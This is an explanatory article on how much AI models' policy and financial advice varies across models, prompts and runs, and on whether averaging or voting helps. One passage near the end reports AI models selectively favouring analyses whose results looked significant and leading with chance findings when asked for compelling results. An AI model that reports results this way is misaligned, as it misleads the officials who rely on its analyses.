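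Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores don't show what a chatbot would advise today. The method is easy to repeat on current models.

### Errors about cause and effect

Chupilkin supplied the projections, so the models could not disagree about what the package would do. In simplified form, an adviser's score is

score = w₁ × effect₁ + w₂ × effect₂ + …

where each effect is what the policy would do to one outcome, and each weight w is how much the adviser cares about that outcome. The weights are matters of value. The effects are matters of fact, though often uncertain ones. An official who simply asks "Should we do this?" leaves both to the model.

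In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the factual part of economic advice by asking 20 models to predict the direction of 10,490 effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. On 1,056 of these questions, people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different answers. For example, a supporter of free markets expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a supporter of intervention may expect no drop in employment.

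The published finding matched one of the two expectations in 878 cases. On average, the models were right 70 per cent of the time when the finding fitted the interventionist view and 60 per cent when it fitted the market view. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a gap in this direction. The gap was widest in health care (20 points) and almost absent in trade (1 point). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on findings that fitted the market view. The average gap changed little across five variants of the prompt.

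Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to ideology, but a simpler explanation fits the averages. The interventionist view was right in 58 per cent of the 878 cases. A model that answered 30 per cent of the cases reliably, and guessed the interventionist answer 58 per cent of the time in the rest, would be right on about 70 per cent of the interventionist findings (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.58) and about 60 per cent of the others (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.42). These match the averages that Lee and colleagues found. A model could therefore produce the typical gap by learning the balance of published results, with no further leaning. But such guessing can produce a gap of at most about 15 points, and three models, including GPT-4o mini, had gaps above 17.

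Either way, most of these models are less likely to give an official a correct account of the evidence on a health policy when that evidence favours the market view.

### How a job rating becomes a policy conclusion

Governments also want to know which jobs AI will change. Many researchers answer this by asking a language model to rate how "exposed" each occupation is, usually with a rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The rating then passes through several steps before it reaches a minister:

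1. A model reads a list of the tasks in each occupation. It marks each task as not exposed, directly exposed (a chatbot alone would at least halve the time it takes) or indirectly exposed (the saving requires extra software).
2. Researchers turn the marks into a score for the occupation. In a common version, this is the share of directly exposed tasks plus half the share of indirectly exposed ones.
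3. They attach the scores to workers, or average them over the jobs in each county.
4. They compare how employment changed in more and less exposed places after chatbots appeared, by fitting: change in employment = a + b × exposure.
5. If b is negative and statistically significant, the report says that employment fell where exposure was higher. A government may then direct retraining money to the exposed occupations.

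Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and tasks, changing only the model in the first step. Pairs of models agreed on 57 to 73 per cent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*.

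The differences also affected the fourth step. Estimates for individual workers varied in size by a factor of 2.4. The county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but insignificant with another's.

The 3.6-fold difference in averages could not have caused that reversal by itself. If one model rated every job 3.6 times as exposed as another did, b would be 3.6 times smaller, but its sign and significance would stay the same. To change the sign, the models have to disagree about which jobs are more exposed. Suppose employment falls by 2 per cent in a county full of accountants and rises by 1 per cent in a county full of advertising managers. A model that scores accountants at 0.6 and advertising managers at 0.3 makes exposure look harmful. A model that scores them at 0.2 and 0.4 makes it look beneficial, with the same employment figures. (The numbers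 are invented.)

In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that one model's ratings predicted employment losses and another's predicted gains. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference could still determine whether a minister funds a retraining programme, since the first model's results gave evidence of job losses while the second's gave no clear evidence either way.

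### Which part of the rating process matters

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, separated the sources of variation. They had nine models from three companies rate 44 work tasks in each of 25 British occupational groups, using a similar rubric with a lower threshold. The table shows how closely two sets of ratings agreed on the order of the 1,100 combinations of task and occupation when only one source changed. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, even if one set were higher than the other by a constant amount.

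| What changed | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Prompt wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

Repeating the same prompt changed the ranking least. Switching between versions of Google's model changed it as much as switching between companies, so a department that stays with one supplier may still get a different ranking after an upgrade.

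The models ranked jobs by exposure similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between their rankings, but differed much more on the level of exposure. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent. That cut-off exaggerates the disagreement, because average exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46 and a modest shift in scores can move many jobs past 0.5. A training agency would therefore get a fairly stable answer about which occupations to help first, but its estimate of how many workers need help would depend largely on the choice of model.

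Whether the choice of model matters also depends on the outcome. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022, whichever of the nine models' ratings they used. After they adjusted for how easily people can do each job from home, seven models' ratings gave significantly positive estimates for online job vacancies and two gave small negative ones. The researchers do not attribute either result to AI, and the pay gap had begun to narrow before ChatGPT appeared.

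Other models have agreed more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) addresses a different question, how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Gemini 3.8 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same correlation with those of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The closer agreement may come from a clearer rubric, or from newer models resembling one another more. Both the rubric and the models were different, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

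Some of the disagreement about exposure, as with the football data, comes from analysts estimating different things rather than from different views of AI's abilities. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, put six exposure measures into the same American employment data and got estimates that differed elevenfold. The estimate with the opposite sign to those from the language-model measures came from a measure of how much the wording of job tasks overlaps with AI patents, which is arguably a different quantity. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) traces its largest difference from the 2023 benchmark to how much credit a task should get for software that nobody has built yet, which is a choice of definition that evidence cannot settle.

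Government agencies already rely on ratings like these. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections* describes how the agency used published exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, to identify occupations that generative AI was likely to affect. The agency released its own exposure categories in August 2026 but warns against reading them as forecasts of job losses, TechInformed reported. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the director of California's Employment Development Department said the department was working to combine such measures with Californian employment data.

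The UK government's *Appendix B* (2026) says that officials "relied heavily" on language models to build a national classification of skills. Henseke and colleagues report that repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, and that the officials revised their scoring procedure as a result.

### Reading the same policy documents

An official may ask a model to summarise a policy, which seems to leave less room for disagreement than asking for a recommendation. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) compared how commercial models interpreted AI policies. Each model got the same checklist and divided its emphasis among five subjects: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience.

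One of the documents was a Biden-era rule, since revoked, on which countries could access the most powerful American AI systems. When asked only what it was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all described it as a national security document. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

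The same pattern appeared across 91 model policies and 883 further documents. Grok typically put more than 70 per cent of the weight on a single subject, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise several aims. DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese models, resembled Grok. Ordinary variation between runs would mostly average out over so many documents, so the models probably differ systematically. Carvão and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the cause is training, hidden instructions or product design, and they expect the pattern to change as companies update their models.

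An official who saw only Grok's reading could have missed the rule's audit requirements. How much weight a summary should give to each aim of a policy is partly a matter of judgement, but the rule either contains audit requirements or it doesn't.

The first section compared two GPT workflows from Turobov and Coyle's test on United Nations documents. The test also included a topic model, a statistical program that groups words that tend to appear together, and a close reading by five experts. The topic model cost very little and produced 14 rough topics, but no quotations to support them. Leam reports that the experts noticed relationships and assumptions that the texts left implicit, and that the AI models missed important context.

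All four methods found the same core areas, so an official who needed only a list of subjects could have used any of them. But the researchers had to decide which of the script's overlapping themes to merge, and a department with different merging rules might have reported different themes from the same output. Turobov and Coyle therefore recommend a written protocol for every such analysis, including a rule that each label must come with a quotation that someone can check.

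### Simulated citizens in Chile

Some researchers use models to predict what the public would choose. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used data from people who had each chosen between pairs of policy proposals, including 1,991 Chileans who made 20 choices each. They described each person to a model and asked it to make the same choices. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, and anyone can download them. This tests prediction rather than advice, but a government might use such results to judge whether a reform would be popular.

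In Chile, the models matched the real person's choice 51 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A simple rule based on each proposal's popularity among other Chileans reached 68 per cent on held-out data.

Two changes to the prompt had large effects at temperature zero:

- **Order.** Swapping which proposal came first changed 17 to 31 per cent of the Chilean choices, depending on the model. The proposals themselves stayed the same.
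- **Labels.** The prompt gave each person's political position as a number on a left–right scale. Adding the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" at its ends changed 28 per cent of Qwen3-32B's choices in Chile, 21 per cent in France and 22 per cent in Brazil.

Without the labels, Qwen partly reversed the Chilean left and right, and the correlation between the real and simulated political divides over the proposals was −0.44. Adding the labels raised the correlation to +0.41 but improved the match with individual Chileans by only about 4 percentage points. A prompt can therefore make a simulated public look politically realistic without making it good at predicting individual choices. The simulated Chileans were also far too alike, with preferences that varied at most 6 per cent as much as those of the real people in the main comparison.

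### The same household with a different answer

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal finance, most clearly separates the effect of chance from the effect of a prompt's content. It used an American survey that had asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. About 41 per cent chose a different answer, out of four, in 2009. Bakshi and colleagues described 800 of the surveyed households to seven recent models and asked what share of its financial assets each household should put in stocks. Each household had two prompts, which were identical except that one gave its 2007 answer and the other its 2009 answer.

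| What changed in the prompt | Average change in recommended stock share, by model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 to 4.2 points |
| Risk answer from 2007 or 2009, all households | 10.5 to 16.3 points |
| The same, only households that changed their answer | 24 to 35 points |

Repeating a prompt barely changed the advice, but changing the risk answer changed it a great deal. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most repeatable model, varied by 0.6 points across repeats of the same prompt and moved by 35 points when the risk answer changed.

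Setting the temperature to zero did not detectably change the effect of the risk answer. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the average effect by at most 2.5 points. This is evidence that the models relied on the risk answer under each wording, but a given household may still have received different advice when the wording changed.

Advice should depend on a client's attitude to risk. The difficulty is that one answer is a poor measure of it. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how far an adviser should trust a change in the answer with a standard formula for unreliable measurements:

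λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's two answers, 0.47, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and the other facts predict, 0.21. The result is 0.33, so when an answer moves by one level, the best estimate of the person's attitude moves by a third of a level. Most of the models instead responded about as strongly as when they were told the answer was very reliable. Part of the change in answers between 2007 and 2009 was probably real, given the financial crisis, but a laboratory retest over six months without a crisis gave similar effects.

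Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of their recommendations more stable, but it also raised the recommended share of stocks for clients unwilling to take any risk from 4 per cent to 22. Asking the client to confirm the answer worked better. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average change in the recommendation from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected the answer. The models still adjusted their advice when the client confirmed that the change was real.

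Advice also depends on what people write in their requests. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked about 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for financial advice and gave the requests to GPT-5.2. The model recommended more stocks to men than to women. The researchers also added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that did not reveal the writer's gender. They found that about two-thirds of the difference came from what men and women had written, and the other third came from the model treating otherwise identical requests differently by gender.

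All of this is personal advice, and policy advice may well vary more between runs, because a policy question has many parts and often no agreed facts, while a stock share is a single number. The nearest equivalent to the risk answer is probably the line in a briefing that describes what the minister wants. If one aide writes "cautious about borrowing" and another writes "willing to borrow for growth", the advice could differ far more between the two versions than between two runs of either one. The model could prompt the user to confirm which is right, or the aides could check with the minister first.

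### Separating values from facts

A minister may want to see a difference in values. If one model recommends a stimulus because it cares most about jobs and another opposes it because it cares most about debt, the minister learns what the choice involves. A difference over whether the stimulus would create jobs calls for evidence, and a difference over what counts as a job "exposed" to AI calls for a definition. A bare recommendation mixes all three, but an official can separate them by asking in stages:

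1. Define the terms and the outcome, and use the same definitions for every model.
2. Ask each model what the policy would do to each outcome, without asking for a recommendation. Check any disagreement against published research or with a specialist.
3. Choose one set of projections, give it to every model and ask for a recommendation. Most of the disagreement that remains will be about how to weigh the outcomes, apart from run-to-run variation, which the official can measure by repeating the prompt.

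The third step is a small version of Chupilkin's experiment, but it can reveal only the values that the models happen to have. All five of his models put unemployment first, so a minister who consulted all of them would not have received advice that put public debt first. Ministers with firm priorities should state them in the prompt, because it is their job, not the model's, to decide how much weight each goal gets.

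## Whether combining several answers makes advice more reliable

An official who gets different advice from different runs or models can combine the answers instead of choosing one. This works well against chance variation but much less well against mistakes the answers share, and it can go wrong when the question is about values.

### Four ways to combine answers

An official can:

- repeat one prompt and take the option that most runs recommend
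- ask the question in several equivalent wordings and average the answers
- ask several models and average their answers or take a vote
- show each model the others' answers, let it revise its own, and then average or vote

Taking the majority answer from several runs makes advice more repeatable when the model clearly favours one option. If 90 per cent of runs favour an option, two officials who each take the majority of five runs disagree less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for single runs. But if only 55 per cent of runs favour the option, voting barely helps, cutting disagreement from 49.5 to 48 per cent. When the vote is close, the official learns more from the count, such as three to two, than from the winning option alone.

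Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. If each run has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority of five is right 68 per cent of the time, but if each run has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took votes among five copies of a small Qwen model. Accuracy rose from 81 to 99 per cent in arithmetic, but only from 48 to 49 per cent in identifying which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

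There is less evidence about averaging answers across different wordings of a question. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing models on many wordings with the same meaning, because even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were sensitive to phrasing. Averaging advice across wordings would make it depend less on how one aide phrased the question, but would not necessarily make it more accurate.

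### What averaging removes

Suppose n answers have errors with the same variance, s², and any two of the errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the average answer's error is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This formula comes from adding the n variances, each equal to s², and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s², then dividing by n². As the official collects more answers, the second term in the brackets shrinks, but the first, r, stays the same.

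For example, five models might each estimate how many jobs a subsidy would create, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10,000 jobs. If the errors are independent, the error of the average estimate has a standard deviation of about 4,500 jobs (10,000 × √0.2). If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation is about 8,200 jobs (10,000 × √0.68).

| Correlation of errors | 1 answer | 5 answers | 20 answers | Unlimited answers |
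|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

With a correlation of 0.6, an average of 20 models is less precise than an average of two independent models, which would have a standard deviation of 7.1. The formula also leaves out bias. If every model overestimates job creation by 5,000 on average, their combined average does too.

Repeated runs of one model share much of their error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten forecasts by GPT-5.1, which had the search tool Perplexity, improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, or by 6.6 per cent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), so lower is better.

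That figure lets us estimate how much of the error was noise. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the run-to-run variance, so the variance must have been about 0.011, or 7 per cent of the original score. The other 93 per cent would remain however many runs were averaged, partly because the model was wrong in the same way each time and partly because nobody can fully predict the future. Averaging improved consistency far more, cutting the error in how well the probabilities of an event and its opposite fitted together by 76 per cent.

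### How often models make the same mistakes

Asking different models helps more if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, so if an official consults the two best models, the second answer may be an especially weak check on the first.

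In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found weaker correlation but a similar result for voting. They analysed the answers of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 555 four-option questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent models:

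n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) ≈ 2.6

The variance formula implies that, at a correlation of 0.285, combining any number of models would reduce variance no more than combining about 3.5 independent ones (1/0.285).

The option with the most votes was right on 88.6 per cent of questions, compared with about 79 per cent for the average model and 95.3 per cent for the best. At least one model had the right answer on 99.8 per cent of questions, but a simple vote often did not select it. When Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its accuracy on other questions, the result rose to 96.2 per cent, slightly above the best model. A simple vote is therefore useful to someone who does not know which model is best, but someone with a good record of the models' past accuracy can do better by using that record.

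The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise" and cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

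This probably overstates how far the models share misconceptions. If all three models sensibly give a true toss-up a 50 per cent chance, they all miss the outcome by 50 percentage points in the same direction, and the calculation counts that as correlated error. The comparison with humans is also rough because the human figures come from other research. But an official who averages the three forecasts still has the shared error, whatever its cause.

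### Averaging forecasts

Forecasts are the best test of averaging because researchers can score them later. There is also an exact rule for how much averaging helps, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, take from earlier work on combining models:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

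Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their mean forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 equals the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.1 from the mean. The squared error of a mean forecast is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but it is only slightly lower when the forecasts are similar. It can also be higher than the squared error of the best individual forecast, as it is here.

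Two recent papers fit this pattern. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaging seven models' forecasts of 104 football matches improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, because the models mostly agreed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that no combination of three or more models beat the best single model in a contest to predict how well new ventures would do. One pair did, but the margin was small enough to be due to chance.

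*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gave four recent models the same search results for questions that opened in September 2026. The average of their forecasts was no better than the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which had a Brier score of 0.217 (lower is better). Prediction market prices scored 0.176.

Their results also suggest that varying the evidence may help more than varying the model. Averaging models that all read the same pages cannot add information missing from those pages. Changing the search service moved one model's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of the four models were 0.027 apart. Where the models did much worse than the market, an AI judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information they lacked as to misreading the information they had.

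Mixing models can still be worthwhile if their errors differ enough. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced its accuracy the most because Grok's forecasts were less like the others', even though Grok was only the third most accurate model alone. The researchers used the same 113 questions to choose the best combination and to score it, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new questions.

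A simple average can also be less accurate than answering "50 per cent" every time. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models without web access about 94 events that took place after their training ended. The average scored 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering "50 per cent" (lower is better). Weights learned from 160 earlier questions improved the score to 0.241. Nine models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. A model's weight depended more on how independent its errors were than on how accurate it was.

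Even the weighted forecast was only slightly better than answering "50 per cent". It also required a record of scored answers, which a ministry rarely has for policy advice.

### What agreement among seven AI advisers predicted

Officials may also treat agreement as a sign that advice is reliable. Ramdowar (2026) tested this in *When AI Advisors Agree*, using forecasts from iPulse AI, an investment research platform developed by a company Ramdowar founded. Its seven AI advisers each have their own approach to investing and a label such as "Ray Dalio" or "Sherlock Holmes". All seven run on Google's Gemini models, so they differ in their instructions rather than in which company made the model.

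Between April and July 2026, the advisers made four rounds of forecasts for 232 assets, mostly shares, about three months ahead. Ramdowar averaged the seven forecasts for each asset and compared them with the 928 actual returns. The averaged forecast was off by 15.15 percentage points, compared with 15.68 for the typical adviser. A forecast that no price would change was off by 14.99 points, but its advantage over the averaged forecast was small enough to be due to chance.

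Ramdowar then sorted the forecasts into quarters by how much the advisers disagreed.

| Disagreement among advisers | Average error of the advisers' mean | Average error of the no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 points | 9.89 points |
| Second quarter | 13.14 points | 13.09 points |
| Third quarter | 16.10 points | 15.81 points |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 points | 21.15 points |

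Agreement among the advisers showed which assets were easy to forecast, but it did not show where their advice added anything. The errors in the middle column doubled from the lowest quarter of disagreement to the highest, which on its own would suggest that agreement was a good sign of reliability. But the errors of the no-change forecast, which made no use of the advisers, rose just as much, because the advisers agreed about assets with steady prices and disagreed about volatile ones.

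An asset's past volatility predicted the size of the advisers' error better than their disagreement did. Their average error was 7.97 points for the quarter of assets with the steadiest recent prices, compared with 10.31 for the quarter on which they agreed most. This advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out the first round. Among assets of similar volatility, disagreement had no clear relationship with error.

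Agreement on direction was linked to better accuracy by one measure but not by another. When at least six advisers agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when fewer agreed. Agreement made no difference to the accuracy of the majority's direction, which was right 54 per cent of the time when fewer than six agreed.

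The average and the majority vote can conflict because an average gives more influence to extreme forecasts. In a hypothetical case where four advisers predict a 1 per cent rise and three predict a 5 per cent fall, the majority expects a rise but the average is a fall of 1.6 per cent. The two methods pointed in different directions in 108 of the 901 cases without a tied vote. An office that combines answers should therefore choose its method before seeing them.

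The four forecasting periods overlapped, and Ramdowar designed the analysis after a first look at the data. Asset prices are also unusually hard to forecast because they already reflect most public information. AI advisers might help more on subjects that fewer people follow closely. Officials can easily make the same comparison with a simple baseline. Before relying on several models' agreement about next year's unemployment, for example, they can check whether predicting no change from the year before has been just as accurate when such models agreed.

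### Letting models revise one another's answers

Agreement is weaker evidence once the models have seen each other's answers, because they may copy them, as the finance agents copied highly rated reports. Discussion could still improve accuracy if good arguments led models to correct their answers.

Debate between agents helped less than voting in tests by Choi and colleagues. Averaged over seven tasks, a single run of the Qwen model was right 72 per cent of the time, a vote of five separate runs 77 per cent, and the best form of debate 74 per cent. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which each agent moves towards whatever its peers answer. Suppose an agent puts 6 of its 10 units of belief on the right answer, and hearing a peer with the same beliefs adds one unit to whichever answer the peer gives. The agent's share of belief in the right answer becomes 7/11 with probability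 0.6 and 6/11 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.6, so in this model discussion changes the agent's beliefs but does not, on average, move them closer to the right answer.

Real agents can depart from this theoretical model by recognising better arguments, and exchanging arguments may help more when the agents are different AI models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's reasoning and revise their forecasts. Groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about 4 per cent, while groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

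In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of three to seven AI judges on questions about science and technology. Neither voting nor discussion significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. An office that wants models to discuss a question should therefore use different models and save their first answers, so that it can see which models changed position and why.

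### Opinion fuzzing

*Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, recommends studying the whole range of answers, not just their average. The name comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many varied inputs to find where it fails. The user asks several models a question in 4 to 20 wordings, with personas such as an expert, a sceptic or a leftist, and then looks for patterns in the answers.

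The proposal gives an invented example about whether the US will have more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. A single answer puts the chance at about 65 per cent. In a wider sample, GPT-5 with a policy-analyst persona gives about 45 per cent, and asking whether the target is "achievable" raises the estimate by 12 points. The sample also includes four answers above 90 per cent that assume vigorous use of federal subsidies. This last finding would be the most useful to an official, because it identifies an assumption to check.

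In a more elaborate version, an AI model plans the sampling. It uses 50 queries for a broad first look and 300 to examine whatever seems odd. At the prices quoted in the proposal, 400 short queries cost between $0.11 and $3.80, depending on the model.

Forecasters already combine answers in the simplest way. The proposal reports that 76 per cent of prize winners in one AI forecasting tournament ran a model repeatedly and took the mean or median. The top entry combined three GPT-4o runs with five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six.

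These precedents support repeated runs and mixed models, but not averaging over personas, which the proposal itself says needs testing first. Adding two more sceptics to the sample would lower the average without any new evidence. The proposal also treats the extra 12 points from the word "achievable" as a bias to correct, but whether something can happen is a different question from whether it will. It is safer to report results separately for each persona and to average only over different wordings of the same question.

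### Choices that depend on values

A middle figure that no model gave can be the best forecast, but a compromise between two policies may have the advantages of neither. Suppose five runs recommend a congestion charge of £15, enough to clear the roads, and five recommend no charge, to protect low-paid commuters. The average is £7.50, which no run recommended and which might leave the roads full and still hurt the commuters.

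Voting avoids this problem when there is one choice to make, but it can fail when advice has several parts. Suppose three runs recommend these budgets:

| | Raise spending? | Raise taxes? | Borrow more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Run 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Each run's budget balances, but the majority's raises spending without funding it. An official who merges several answers by keeping the points most of them share can produce such a plan without noticing. Voting on complete budgets prevents this, although here it would produce a three-way tie.

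A majority of runs also has no special authority on questions of value. If seven runs in ten put jobs before debt, that reflects how the developer trained the model and how the official phrased the question, not the views of voters. It is more useful to keep one complete answer for each position, with its reasons and the number of runs that supported it. The minister can then see the choice between clear roads and cheaper commuting, which a single charge of £7.50 would have hidden.

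## What the cases share and how to measure the spread

Averaging ten runs of one model helps little if most of the disagreement is between models. An office therefore needs to know where the variation in its advice comes from before deciding what to combine, and the experiments so far point to different sources.

### The cases side by side

| Study | Task | Models | Answers | What varied | What moved the answer most | Did the decision change? |
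|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Alexander | Public appointments | 6 | 480 | Model, prompt format, temperature, run | Data preparation | Seldom; most slopes were near zero |
| *When AI Analysts Disagree* | Six market trends | 2 | 150 | Model, run | Choice of measure | Yes; trading volume rose or fell |
| Bertran and colleagues | Three hypotheses | 4 | 4,946 | Model, persona, run | Orders to find support | Yes; verdicts moved by 34 and 66 points on two hypotheses |
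| Miao and colleagues | Four research questions | 1 | 160 | Persona, run | Persona | Yes; opposed personas reached opposed findings |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Immigration and welfare | 2 | 20 per prompt | Model, opinion, request for support, run | Request for support | Yes for Claude Code; hardly for Codex |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Military crisis | 5 | 400 per model for the main prompt | Temperature, wording, scenario, run | Repeating at the default temperature | Not counted; some pairs gave opposite advice |
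| Jensen and colleagues | Nuclear policy | 8 | 380,560 | Model, state, framing, option order, run | State being advised | Yes; 24% of escalation prompts drew both nuclear and non-nuclear advice |
| Touchent | Fictional nuclear game | 9 | 30 per version | Model, language, position | Language, for some models | Yes; Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% |
| Chupilkin | Stimulus package | 5 | 64,000 | Model, projections, run | Projected unemployment | Yes; three of five averages fell below 50 |
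| Yin and colleagues | Jobs exposed to AI | 3 | Ratings of every listed task | Model | Model | Yes; evidence of job losses appeared or vanished |

A study can only detect variation from the factors it changes. Yin and colleagues changed only the model, so they could not have found that another factor mattered more.

In the data-analysis studies, answers tended to cluster according to a few analysis choices. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95 per cent of the variance in the trading-volume results, and the choice between the stock and flow of immigrants strongly influenced whether the immigration estimates were positive or negative. Gunsilius and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models. They ran GPT-6-Luna on 3,000 random subsets of data from a well-known study of the minimum wage in fast-food restaurants. Most of the differences in statistical significance came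 from how the model counted employees and whether it adjusted for the restaurant chain. However, no list of choices is complete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analysis decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their list of categories.

Models also differed from one another in stable ways. Sonnet 4.6 usually measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while Opus 4.6 never did. In the minimum-wage test, three OpenAI models were 1.7 to 2 times as likely to choose their original analysis when its result looked at least as significant as it had at first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency. Claude was still prone to selection when asked for a compelling finding, and often led with one that was due to chance.

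The studies found different amounts of variation between runs of the same model. Repeating a prompt changed the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 points in the household-finance study, but all five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of nuclear escalation prompts. The household prompts supplied most of the facts that the advice depended on, which may explain part of the gap. Opposed personas also had mixed effects, steering Sonnet 4.6 but not Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

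OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all of their models in the table. Gunsilius and colleagues cite research by Queen and Zou, who found that most results about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months of publication. The table is therefore a better guide to what an office should vary when testing a model than to how much its current model's advice will vary.

### A study with 200 answers

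Suppose a ministry wants to know whether to extend a subsidy for apprenticeships. It asks models to score the proposal from 0 (end the subsidy) to 100 (extend it), and will extend the subsidy if the score is at least 50. To measure the spread, it can:

1. choose four models, preferably from different companies
2. write five wordings that colleagues agree ask the same question
3. run every wording ten times on every model, each time in a new conversation

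That makes 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 answers. Each score is a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + wording effect + interaction + run effect

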